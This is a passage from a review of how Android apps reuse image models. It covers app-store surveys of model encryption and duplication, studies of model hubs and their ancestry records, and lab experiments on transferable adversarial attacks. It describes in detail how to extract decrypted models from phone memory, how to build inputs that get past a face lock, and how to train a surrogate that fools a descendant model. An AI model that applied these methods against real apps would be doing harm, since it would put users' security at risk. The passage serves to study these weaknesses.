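Sun and colleagues thought that a file's being unreadable was a poor sign of encryption, so they measured entropy instead. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values, and it ranges from 0 to 8. Encryption makes a file look random, with an entropy close to 8, while the unencrypted models from the 360 store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. They set the cut-off at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also score high.

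By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps with models (41%) left them unprotected. The share was 34% in the 360 store, 41% in Tencent and 74% in Google Play. Of the 6,522 individual model files, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected, though the paper misprints this percentage as 77%.

Encryption often failed to keep the model secret. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phone, searched its memory for the decrypted model, and report that this worked for 66% of the apps with protected models. That figure presumably covers only the apps they ran, because they also report that 18 distinct models they extracted appear in 347 apps, which they put at 43% of all apps with protected models. Nayan and colleagues explain why nobody tests a whole store this way. Many apps require registration or a login before they use their model, and the researcher has to find and trigger the right function in each one.

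Researchers can tell that two apps share an encrypted model without decrypting it, because identical files have the same checksum. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted file in 81 apps. It was a liveness detector from SenseTime, which sells such models to app developers. A liveness detector checks that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph. Across the three stores, 78% of the encrypted models appeared in more than one app.

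Much of this sharing is probably ordinary business, since SenseTime's customers pay to use its models. But the researchers also found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence (12 companies in one case), and they suspect that many of these uses were illegal. The count would miss any model file that a vendor encrypted differently for each customer, so the actual amount of sharing could be higher.

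The other surveys mostly leave out encrypted models, so if those models are shared more often than others, these surveys underestimate sharing. The effect is likely to be large in the 360 store, where 81% of encrypted models were shared, but smaller in Google Play, where 25% were shared and few apps used encryption. Almeida and colleagues and both Huang surveys used Google Play.

### Identical files from a library

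Most models in these surveys are exact copies of others. Almeida and colleagues found only 318 different models among 1,666 (19.1%), or about five copies of each on average. Some models are copied more often than others. Over half of the image models detect objects, and the most common of these is FSSD, a ready-made detector that appeared even in Google's Gallery Go and Arts & Culture apps. BlazeFace, a public face detector, was also very common.

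Many developers who ship such a model never picked one from a hub, but added a library for scanning barcodes or finding faces that includes its own model files. Huang and colleagues traced 182 of their 267 models (68%) to one such library, Google Mobile Vision. In the later crawl by Huang and Chen, 1,120 of 1,345 models (83%) were unchanged copies from the same library, and 280 of the 394 apps had no other models.

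Almeida and colleagues do not break down their duplicates by library, but their counts suggest something similar. They found 197 face-detection models and 192 contour-detection models, and a natural explanation for the close numbers is that many apps received both in one bundle.

These copies are the clearest case of shared models, since every app runs exactly the same weights. They are also more like shared code than like the retrained models that most security research studies. A count of "similar models" that included them would mostly measure how popular Google's library is. In the results of Huang and colleagues, 234 of all 267 models (88%) had at least 80% structural similarity to another model in the collection. Without the 182 library copies, the count is 52 out of 85 (61%).

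The remaining 85 models still included seven identical pairs, each from two different apps. Others were near-copies, such as a model in one of Google's photo apps that matched one in a GIF app except for one additional layer. Of the models that closely resembled another, 75% had the structure of MobileNet.

### Models with the architecture of a public model

To find out how many developers had started from a public model, Huang and colleagues compared the 85 remaining app models with the 91 models then on TensorFlow Hub. For 43 of the app models (50.59%), the closest match had a structural similarity of at least 80%.

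The introduction and conclusion of the same paper give this figure as 61.18%, or 52 out of 85. The results section lists the 43 models by type, and the counts add up, so 50.59% is better supported. The 61.18% may come from a mix-up, since 52 is also the number of models outside the library group that resembled another *app* model.

Of the 43 models, 21 matched MobileNetV1 or V2, nine matched an object detector built around MobileNetV1, and seven matched DeepLabv3, which marks the outline of objects in a picture. The other six matched InceptionV3, SqueezeNet, a Google object locator or PoseNet, which finds the position of a person's body. No text or speech model closely matched anything on the hub, but this is weak evidence about text and speech apps in general because the researchers had deliberately collected apps that work with images.

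Huang and Chen report their main result by app instead of by model. They removed the 280 apps that had only Google Mobile Vision. Of the 114 left, 53 (46%) used a model that they classified as fine-tuned from TensorFlow Hub. There are two problems with treating this as confirmation of the earlier 50.59%.

One is the change of unit. The 53 apps contained 56 such models, while the whole collection had 225 models from outside Google Mobile Vision. By model, the share is therefore only 25%, half that of the earlier survey, even though the newer similarity formula is, as printed, more lenient. Here is how the two collections compare:

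| Public model | Huang and colleagues | Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 and V2 | 21 | 24 |
| InceptionV3 | 2 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | 1 | 1 |
| Object detector with MobileNetV1 | 9 | 9 |
| Google object locator | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLabv3 | 7 | 17 |
| PoseNet | 1 | 1 |
| All matching models | 43 | 56 |
| All models outside Google Mobile Vision | 85 | 225 |

The other problem is that the collections probably overlap. Five of the seven rows are identical, the crawls were almost the same size, and the same two researchers worked on both. The second survey is best treated as an enlarged version of the first. It added 140 models from outside the library, but only 13 more that resembled a public model.

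Both papers call the matching models fine-tuned, but a model trained from scratch with the same architecture could also match structurally. Small developers seem unlikely to have trained from scratch, given the cost.

### Models with the same weights

Matches in weights are rarer than matches in architecture. Huang and colleagues found that 6 of their 43 matching models had a parametric similarity above 95% to the public model, which they interpret as a sign of feature extraction. They report lower scores for the others, but always found some layers with the same parameters.

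Almeida and colleagues compared the weights of app models with one another. Excluding duplicates, 9.02% of the models shared at least 20% of their weights with another model, and 4.2% differed from another model in at most three layers. If these are percentages of the 318 distinct models, they come to about 29 and 13 models. Almeida and colleagues conclude that developers commonly retrain only the last few layers of a public model. Their figures show that some developers do this, but 13 models are weak evidence that the practice is common.

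At first sight, 9.02% seems to contradict the 50.59% of Huang and colleagues. An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose ten apps each contain a MobileNetV2:

- Two developers downloaded the public model, froze all its layers and trained a new classifier.
- Three downloaded it and retrained every layer.
- Five trained the same architecture from scratch.

A structural comparison with the hub matches all ten models. A layer-by-layer comparison of weights between the apps matches only the first two. Neither method gives the correct number of descendants, which is five.

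The surveys also differ in what they compare each model with. Huang and colleagues compared app models with a hub, so a model could count as a match even if no other app used that base. Almeida and colleagues compared apps only with other apps, so they would have found no match if a developer had frozen a public model that nobody else in the sample used. They also removed all exact copies first, whereas Huang and colleagues removed only those from one library. In the 2021 Huang survey, 213 models had exactly the same parameters as another app model. Subtracting the 182 library copies leaves 31 of the 85 other models, more than a third, and removing all exact duplicates would have taken out many of these.

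Among models outside the big libraries, around a tenth share enough of their weights with another app's model for a simple comparison to detect it, and between a quarter and a half have the architecture of a public model. The proportion descended from a public model could be anywhere between these figures, or somewhat higher if many developers changed their models enough to escape both tests. A survey could narrow this range by measuring the distance between weights, as Horwitz and colleagues did in the laboratory.

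### Which apps the figures describe

All five surveys cover Android. Xu and colleagues chose it because it accounted for 88% of smartphone shipments in the second quarter of 2018. iPhone developers have Apple's own format and libraries, so they may reuse models differently. The two surveys based on popularity rankings also left out paid apps.

Almeida and colleagues identified the purpose of 1,531 models, and 1,495 of them processed images or video. Only 17 worked with text, mostly for autocomplete. MobileNet's prominence in the results reflects this focus on images, since a text model can't be derived from an image classifier.

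The counts are also old for such a fast-changing field. The newest dated snapshot is from April 2021, and the number of models in popular apps had doubled in the 14 months before it. In 2024, Nayan and colleagues still relied on the surveys by Xu and Sun to describe model protection in apps. Since then, small language models have started to run on phones and in browsers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, describes a rapidly growing supply of public pre-trained models for mobile devices. This could lead more developers to reuse a model, but it could also spread them over many more base models, making any two apps less likely to share one.

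## Studies of model hubs and developers: how base models are chosen and adapted

App-store surveys show which models developers shipped, but not why they chose them or what they checked beforehand. Researchers have asked developers directly and searched hub pages and public code for evidence of reuse. Most of this work is about Hugging Face, the largest hub, where text models are the most common.

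### Choosing and checking a base model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. They approached the top model contributors, and the interviewees had uploaded between 4 and 2,500 models each. A small app developer probably has much less experience.

Most of the 12 took a model from the hub and fine-tuned it or built a new model on top of it. They first decided whether a ready-made model would do, then picked an architecture and a model that used it. They retrained and tested a few candidates on their own task before deploying one. They often chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, and almost all treated popularity as a useful sign. These habits lead developers to the same base models for reasons that have little to do with security.

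Ten of the 12 participants complained that model pages leave out details, such as the training data or the licence. Nine had found that models performed differently from their advertised figures. Only three brought up security or privacy. Some cared little whether anyone maintained a base model, since they were going to retrain it anyway. One mentioned a large language model with known problems from its first training, which nobody had retrained because it was too large. A flaw in a base model can therefore remain long after people know about it.

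Jiang and colleagues also checked how widely Hugging Face users had adopted the hub's protections, using a snapshot of 63,182 models from August 2022. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had verified their identity. In 132 of the model repositories (0.2%), contributors had signed changes with a cryptographic key, which lets others confirm who made them. The hub's malware scanner had flagged no models, but this is little evidence that they were free of backdoors, because such scanners look for harmful code and a backdoor can be entirely in the weights.

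In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 people whose GitHub projects use such models (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Fewer than 6% of the 2,535 people they invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

| Answer | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Model size is critical when choosing | 51.2% | 40.3% |
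| Disclosure of the base model is critical | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Download figures are critical | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Security flaws in weights or code are a top-three worry | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Undocumented upstream models are a top-three worry | 16.0% | 6.3% |
| Verify the base model from tags and model pages | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Verify it from the organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Verify it by a manual audit or by inspecting weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

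Security scores low partly because respondents could choose only three of eleven listed worries. Users worried most that a model would not perform as claimed (42.1%). Popularity also mattered less in the survey than in the interviews. Only 2.4% of publishers and 8.3% of users called "likes" and similar signals critical, and even download figures ranked well below model size.

Ajibode and colleagues also asked model publishers and users what they do when they suspect a flaw in a base model. Both groups relied more on testing their own model's behavior than on working out which of their models depend on the flawed one. Such tests can easily miss a backdoor, because they are unlikely to include its trigger. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users said they trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

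### How strongly reuse concentrates on a few models

In *PeaTMOSS*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2024) collected data on 281,638 models, nearly all from Hugging Face, and searched public GitHub projects for Python code that loads them. They could identify the models by name in 15,129 projects. Those projects loaded only 2,530 different models, less than 1% of those in the dataset, and on average 17.5 projects loaded each one.

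Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied how models descend from one another, using the family links that people had recorded for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Counting only fine-tuning, they found 191,072 parent-child links and 119,795,843 pairs of siblings (models with the same parent).

The number of sibling pairs shows that fine-tuned models, the children, are spread unevenly across their parents. A parent with *n* children accounts for *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one large family produces far more pairs than many small ones. If every parent had ten children, the 191,072 children would form about 860,000 pairs. The actual number is about 140 times as high, and a fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings on average. Two fine-tuned models picked at random have about a 1 in 150 chance of sharing a parent, the same as if the children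 were divided equally among 150 parents. The chance that they share a more distant ancestor is higher.

Downloads are another measure of concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of them. Their share then fell as independent developers and online communities published more models. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of recent downloads. Even the most popular recent model, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8%.

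To calculate these shares, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. The rule also excludes any real use of old base models such as MobileNetV2, so the shares are weak evidence about the image models that researchers keep finding in apps.

### Depth, licences and descriptions

Most family trees are shallow. The data of Laufer and colleagues contain 40,922 chains of three fine-tuned models or their bases. Each fine-tuned model has only one parent, so the same number, 21% of the fine-tuned models, have a recorded grandparent. Only 10,965 (6%) have a great-grandparent. A few lines of descent, including ones with other kinds of adaptation, reach nearly 40 generations.

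IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations, which is an ordinary depth for a model family tree. Of its 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Laufer and colleagues found that, across the hub, quantised models are also much less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants.

About two thirds of the models had a *model card*, the page on which a publisher describes a model. On average, the parent model's card was roughly twice as long as the child's. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that their owners used software to write the descriptions.

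In 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, the child model had a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the Gemma terms. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that requirement. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these licence changes may breach the original terms. Since licences can change, a different licence doesn't rule out a shared ancestor.

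In the GitHub data, Jiang and colleagues found a known licence conflict in only 0.24% of the pairs of model and project. But they had no legal analysis to apply to another 47%, mainly because many projects don't state a licence.

### Who writes down a model's ancestry

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent in the base_model field of the model card's header. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the hub uses this header to display the base model, licence and training datasets on the model's page. The model's configuration file also often contains the name of the model that training started from.

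Neither the model card nor the configuration file reliably identifies a model's parent, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats both as unverified leads. People often fill in the configuration file by hand, or their software writes a reference that makes sense only on their own computer, such as the name of a local folder. For some models, the parent is listed only in the card, and for others only in the configuration file.

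Most model repositories on Hugging Face don't list a base model. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, checked all 2,751,212 of them in March 2026 and found information about the base model in 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. The entries that exist can be wrong, because users copy them from other models or edit them by hand. A model trained from scratch has no base model to list, but Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of the hub's models as fine-tuned. If that is even roughly right, most of the models with blank entries do have a base model.

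The text of a model card sometimes names a base model that isn't recorded elsewhere. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 links between a derived model and its known base, in a dataset whose publishers had removed the cards' headers. A simple program listed every model name in the remaining text. The list included the right base model in 54.3% of cases, nearly always as the first name mentioned. The result probably doesn't apply to models with no recorded base, whose owners are likely to write less.

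Even a model of a type commonly used on phones can appear on a hub with no record of its origin. *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation* (2023) examines a MobileNetV2 model on Hugging Face that had no documentation at the time. The investigators searched for the kind of picture that each of its 1,000 categories responds to, and for 991 of them the search ended at a specific ImageNet category. They concluded that the model had almost certainly been trained on ImageNet. The search identified the training data but not where the weights came from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) calls for methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, as Horwitz and colleagues had done with their family trees.

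Finding a model's parent by comparing weights is difficult across a whole hub, because comparing every pair of models means reading all their weights, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Lan and colleagues wanted to save storage space by keeping only the differences between similar models, so they computed a short fingerprint for each block of weights and compared the fingerprints instead. They found that the closest match for a block was often in a related model other than the declared base, so the closest match in weights is not always the parent.

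### How the record disappears on the way to an app

Suppose the developer of the cat-and-dog app downloads a well-documented MobileNetV2 from a hub and retrains it on a private computer. The developer doesn't have to upload the result, and a company may prefer to keep it private. If nobody uploads it, the hub has no page for the new model and no link from it to MobileNetV2, so the family trees of Laufer and colleagues can't include it.

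The next loss happens at conversion. The model card and the configuration file are separate from the weights, and the converter has no need of the card to produce a .tflite file that runs. Developers can attach a description to the converted file, but the model works just as well without one. Unless somebody has deliberately copied the ancestry record into the app, the only remaining clues are the file name, the layer names and the weights, and some developers remove the names too. (Inventories of model components, one of the proposed remedies, would keep the record with the app.)

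A developer may also download a copy that someone else has converted. Longpre and colleagues found that over 22% of recent downloads went to three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for example by quantising them. A developer who uses such a copy depends on the repackager to name the original model.

All this results from how developers and hubs handle model files. Neither the hub studies nor the app surveys measured how often developers still know which base model their app's model came from.

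### What is known about mobile developers

The two surveys by Huang and his co-authors searched TensorFlow Hub, then Google's main model collection, for the base models that app models came from. Google moved the collection to Kaggle, its data-science website, in late 2023, and its LiteRT guide now directs developers to Kaggle or Hugging Face. Some developers don't use a hub because their model comes inside a library such as Google Mobile Vision. It is unclear how many developers use each source. Repeating the Huang surveys would take much more work now that Hugging Face alone holds millions of models.

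The interviews and the questionnaire contain very little about phones. Jiang and colleagues recruited people by the number of models they had uploaded, and Ajibode and colleagues recruited publishers and GitHub contributors, so neither group represents app developers. One of the 12 interviewees mentioned phones, saying that most models come in PyTorch or TensorFlow form, which makes them harder to deploy on mobile devices. This would limit mobile developers to models that convert easily or that somebody has already converted, though the evidence is one person's remark.

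Hub statistics are poor evidence about the models in apps. Nearly all the app models that Almeida and colleagues identified work with images, but image models made up only 6.3% of the reuse from Hugging Face in the GitHub data of Jiang and colleagues. They made up 96% of the reuse from PyTorch Hub, a much smaller collection. The GitHub data also covered only Python code, while developers usually write Android apps in Java or Kotlin. Model sizes differ too, with the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 having 406 million weights, well over a hundred times as many as MobileNetV2.

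Some recently downloaded models look more like phone models. In the latest year of data from Longpre and colleagues, two of the ten most downloaded models were small versions of Llama and Qwen with 4-bit weights, packaged for MLC, which runs language models in browsers and on phones. Each accounted for about 1% of downloads, but download counts don't show how many copies ended up in mobile apps.

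## Laboratory experiments: adversarial examples that carry over from a base model

Many developers start from the same few base models, so an attacker who can fool one of these models may also be able to fool the apps built on it. To test this, researchers have built their own models from known base models in the laboratory. They know which base model each one came from and which layers stayed frozen, whereas the app-store surveys had to infer both.

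### Why one altered picture can fool several models

A retrained image model has two parts. The reused part, *g*, turns a picture *x* into a list of features, such as the 1,280 numbers in the cat-and-dog model. The new classifier, *h*, turns those features into an answer. The whole model is *h*(*g*(*x*)).

An attacker who has only the public base model knows *g* but not *h*. The attacker can still search for a small change *δ* that makes *g*(*x* + *δ*) very different from *g*(*x*). If the developer froze *g*, the app's model computes exactly the same altered features, which are the only input to *h*.

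Suppose *g* produces only two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the attacker moves a picture's features from (1.0, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.9). Three apps share this *g* but have different classifiers, each of which answers "yes" when its score is above zero:

| Classifier's score | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ − *z*₂ | 0.8 | −0.6 | changes |
| 2*z*₁ − *z*₂ | 1.8 | −0.3 | changes |
| *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | stays the same |

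The last classifier adds the two features, so the fall of 0.7 in one cancels the rise of 0.7 in the other. In general, if a classifier multiplies the features by weights *w* and adds a constant, its score changes by *w* · Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is the shift in the features. The answer flips only if this change carries the score past zero. A large shift in the features will probably mislead many classifiers, but it may not mislead a particular one.

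The attacker can do better by copying the features of another picture. If an altered photograph of a malignant mole had exactly the same features as a photograph of healthy skin, every *h* would give both the same answer. In practice, a change too small to notice brings the mole's features close to those of the healthy skin but doesn't make them identical.

This assumes that the developer did not change *g*. Fine-tuning gives the app's model a different function, *g*′, so the same altered picture may shift its features less or in another direction.

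### The first experiments

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) tested the feature-copying attack in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. They altered a source picture until its features at a chosen layer of the base model were as close as possible to those of a target picture, within a limit on visible change. The attack needed no trial queries to the descendant. A *targeted* attack succeeded if the descendant gave the altered picture the target's label, and an *untargeted* attack succeeded if it gave any wrong label.

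The researchers trained four descendants and attacked each with 1,000 source pictures:

| Task | Base model | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50 | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

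Attacks succeed less often when fewer layers are frozen, but the four tests also differ in their subject, their base model and the amount of change allowed, so attacks on different layers of the same descendant are better evidence. With the traffic-sign model, success peaked when the researchers copied features at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was lower at layers before and after it. With the face model, targeted attacks succeeded more than 88% of the time from layer 13 onward but only about 1% of the time at layer 10. Early layers respond to lines and edges, and a barely visible change to one person's face can't make its edges match another's.

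The 100% success rate for untargeted attacks on irises is less impressive because the researchers found that this model was very sensitive to noise of any kind. Success stayed near 100% whichever layer they attacked.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, in which they made ordinary adversarial examples for the complete base model, including its original classifier, and tested them on the descendants. Fewer than 0.3% fooled a descendant. A change just large enough to cross the border between two of the base model's own categories may hardly affect the features that a new classifier relies on, so the attacker has to target *g* itself.

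Developers with little data have the most reason to freeze layers, so they are the most exposed to adversarial examples that carry over from the base model. When the researchers cut the face training set from 90 pictures per person to 50, the model with only its last layer retrained was still 97.69% accurate. Retraining two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%.

An attacker who can't see the model file must also find out which base model to use. Wang and colleagues devised a test for models in which only the last layer is new. Such a layer computes *W* · *g*(*x*) + *b*, where *g*(*x*) is the set of features the base model extracts from picture *x*. For each candidate base model, they made a picture whose features were all close to zero. If the candidate was the right one, this left only the constants *b*, which were almost equal across categories. They used the Gini coefficient, where 0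 means perfect equality, to measure how unequal the outputs were. Across seven descendants, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right base model and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The test could even tell apart two releases of InceptionV3. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, in which more than the last layer had changed.

### Attacks that need no target picture

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, made inputs for getting past a face lock without a photograph of the owner. Each input gives one feature a very large value and keeps the others near zero, so the person whose score depends most on that feature gets the highest score.

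For example, suppose the feature has a weight of 0.03 in one person's score and 0.01 in another's. In ordinary face pictures, the largest feature averaged about 24. At that value, the scores are 0.72 and 0.24, and softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives 62% confidence in the first person. Rezaei and Liu aimed for a value of 1,000, which raises the scores to 30 and 10 and the confidence to above 99.99%.

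When the last layer of VGG-Face was retrained to recognise 5 people, 87.82% of the adversarial inputs matched one of them with over 99% confidence. With 20 people, the figure was 79.16%. Random photographs of strangers matched one of the 5 people 12.60% of the time. An attacker can't easily choose whom to impersonate, since matching each of the 20 people at least once took 413 attempts. But the inputs depend only on the base model, so an attacker could prepare one set and try it on every app with the same frozen layers.

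These inputs aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they can start from a blank image and don't have to resemble a natural picture. A developer can easily detect them by checking for unusually large feature values, since the largest value in any normal face picture was 47.22. Rezaei and Liu report that success fell to 0.27% when they limited the feature values of their inputs to 200.

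The attack also succeeded less often as they retrained more layers, but they still considered it effective and retraining a poor defence. In a survey from the same year, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), the same two researchers say that changing the feature extractor considerably is the most effective defence against this family of attacks. Both views can be right if ordinary retraining on a small dataset changes the features too little to stop the attack.

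In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) returned to small changes in natural pictures. They assumed that the attacker knows the base model but not the descendant's categories or how many it has. Their attack used the base model's original ImageNet classifier to push each picture towards an ImageNet category other than the most likely one. The descendant sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images in 10 everyday categories, and all its convolutional layers were frozen.

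The attack raised the descendant's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same strength raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the base model at all. (The paper calls the shared network ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 in another, but it consistently describes the attack as using the same feature extractor as the victim.)

This attack resembles the one that almost always failed for Wang and colleagues, since both used the base model's own classifier. The two attacks probably differ in strength. The earlier one is of a type that seeks the smallest change that works on the base model, while Abdelkader and colleagues kept strengthening the change within a fixed limit and so probably moved the features further.

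### A surrogate with two categories

In Huang and Chen's experiments, the attacker also has the app's model file from the phone. Because such a file doesn't provide gradients, the attacker trains a small, related model to get them.

The attacker downloads the identified base model in trainable form, freezes the same layers the developer froze, and adds a classifier with only two categories, the one to attack and one other. The training pictures come from public sources, and the attacker keeps only those that the app's model classifies correctly. Random rotations and flips enlarge a small training set. The attacker then uses standard methods to compute adversarial examples on the resulting surrogate model, which covers a single category.

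In an improved version of the attack, the attacker chooses the second category by showing the app's model many pictures of the first and checking which category it most often mistakes them for. In one example, a traffic-sign model recognised 532 "no passing" signs correctly and mistook 32 for one other sign, far more than for any of the alternatives listed. The attacker then trains the surrogate to separate these two signs, because the app's model is already prone to confusing them.

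Huang and Chen tested this on models they had trained themselves, with every layer of the base model frozen. Each test used 50 pictures of one category, such as bougainvillea or stop signs, which the target model had classified correctly. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of altered pictures that the target got wrong:

| Base model and task | Base model alone | Two-class surrogate | Improved surrogate |
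|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, flowers | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3, flowers | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| ResNet50V2, flowers | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2, everyday objects | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| MobileNetV2, traffic signs | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

In every row, the surrogate's success rate was at least twice that of the base model alone, and the improved surrogate's was higher still. The individual rates are much less certain. With only 50 pictures, a measured rate of 0.36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.50. The paper also reports the MobileNetV2 flower test in four tables, where the success rate for the base model alone is 0.14 in three and 0.22 in the other, and the rate for the improved surrogate ranges from 0.44 to 0.48.

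The comparison also favors the surrogate. Huang and colleagues had used the "base model alone" attack on models from real apps in 2021. Huang and Chen attribute its poor results to its reliance on the base model's own decision boundaries. Wang and colleagues gave the same explanation for their success rate of under 0.3%. An attack on the features, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, would have been a fairer comparison. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from training a surrogate and how much from no longer aiming at irrelevant categories.

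Success also depended on the attack algorithm. On the flower task with the basic surrogate, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which makes nearly invisible changes, succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 34% and 36% for two attacks that make slightly larger changes. This fits the idea that the smallest change that fools one model is often too small to fool a related one.

Huang and Chen suggest that the MobileNetV2 flower model was the easiest to fool because more accurate models are more sensitive to small changes, but their other results don't support this. The models for everyday objects and traffic signs had almost the same accuracy (81.79% and 82.70%), yet the basic surrogate's success rate was 0.14 on everyday objects and 0.72 on traffic signs. Their explanation for the traffic signs is more convincing: many signs look alike, so a small change is enough to make the model mistake one for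 another.

### More retraining did not protect the target

If a descendant inherits its weakness through frozen layers, retraining more of them should make it safer. Huang and Chen varied the number of retrained layers in the MobileNetV2 flower model, not counting the new classifier, and found something else:

| Layers retrained | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
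| Base model alone | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Two-class surrogate | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Improved surrogate | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the row for the base model alone, success averages 0.15 for the retrained models and is 0.22 for the frozen one, roughly as the simple theory predicts. But the difference is three or four pictures out of 50, and it disappears if the frozen model's true rate is the 0.14 found in the other tables.

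The surrogate's success instead rises from 0.36 to an average of 0.53. This rise is harder to attribute to chance because all six retrained models were easier to fool than the frozen one. Huang and Chen take the row as a sign that their attack works for any kind of retraining, but they don't discuss why it works better on the retrained models.

One possible reason is that the attacker retrains the same layers of the surrogate, also on pictures of bougainvillea. The upper layers of both models may then come to depend on similar details of that flower, while the base model stays unchanged. Another possibility is that retraining on about 60 pictures per kind of flower made the target more fragile. The researchers had trained the targets, so they could have checked this by attacking them directly with gradients. A similar rise in success rates would have suggested that the targets were more fragile.

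None of these models was fully fine-tuned. Even the most heavily retrained target shared 94 of MobileNetV2's 154 reusable layers with the base model. The flower model of Wang and colleagues had no frozen layers, so it is better evidence about full fine-tuning, although their attacker had only the base model and no retrained surrogate.

In all the picture experiments so far, the researchers fed altered image files straight into the model. An attacker would have to get such a picture into somebody else's app, which normally takes its pictures from the user's camera. Huang, Zheng and colleagues classify attacks that use a related model as "model similarity exploitation", and caution that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about how an app is deployed.

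### Phone versions that expose a server model

Some companies keep a large model on a server and put a smaller version of it in their app. The large model is private, but anyone can extract the smaller one from the app. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) tested whether having the smaller model helps an attacker fool the larger one. They built 19 pairs of server and phone models for two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

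The experiments measured success by the *relative fooling rate*, which is the drop in the server model's accuracy caused by adversarial examples computed on the phone model, divided by the drop caused by examples computed on the server model itself. If examples computed on the server model reduce its accuracy from 90% to 0% and examples computed on the phone model reduce it from 90% to 45%, the rate is 0.5.

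They also ran an attack that refines each picture by sending versions of it to the server, using up to 4,000 queries per picture. The table gives the relative fooling rate for the stronger of their two direct methods, followed by the average number of queries for the refining attack. The server model is a ResNet50.

| What the attacker has | CIFAR-10 rate | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet rate | ImageNet queries |
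|---|---|---|---|---|
| No related model | – | 3,047 | – | 2,559 |
| ResNet50 trained separately | 0.66 | 864 | 0.74 | 650 |
| MobileNetV2 trained separately | 0.72 | 656 | 0.35 | 1,841 |
| Pruned copy of the server model | 1.00 | 15 | 0.77 | 601 |
| 8-bit copy of the server model | 1.00 | 14 | 1.00 | 12 |

An 8-bit copy of the server model, made by rounding its weights, was as useful to the attacker as the server model itself. Without a related model, the attacker needed about 200 times as many queries and fooled the server on only 28% of CIFAR-10 images and 38% of ImageNet images.

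A pruned copy was almost as good as the 8-bit one on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, it was hardly better than a ResNet50 that shared no weights with the server, and its results varied a lot between runs. In this case it needed about four times fewer queries, which is below the paper's headline range of 10 to 100 times fewer.

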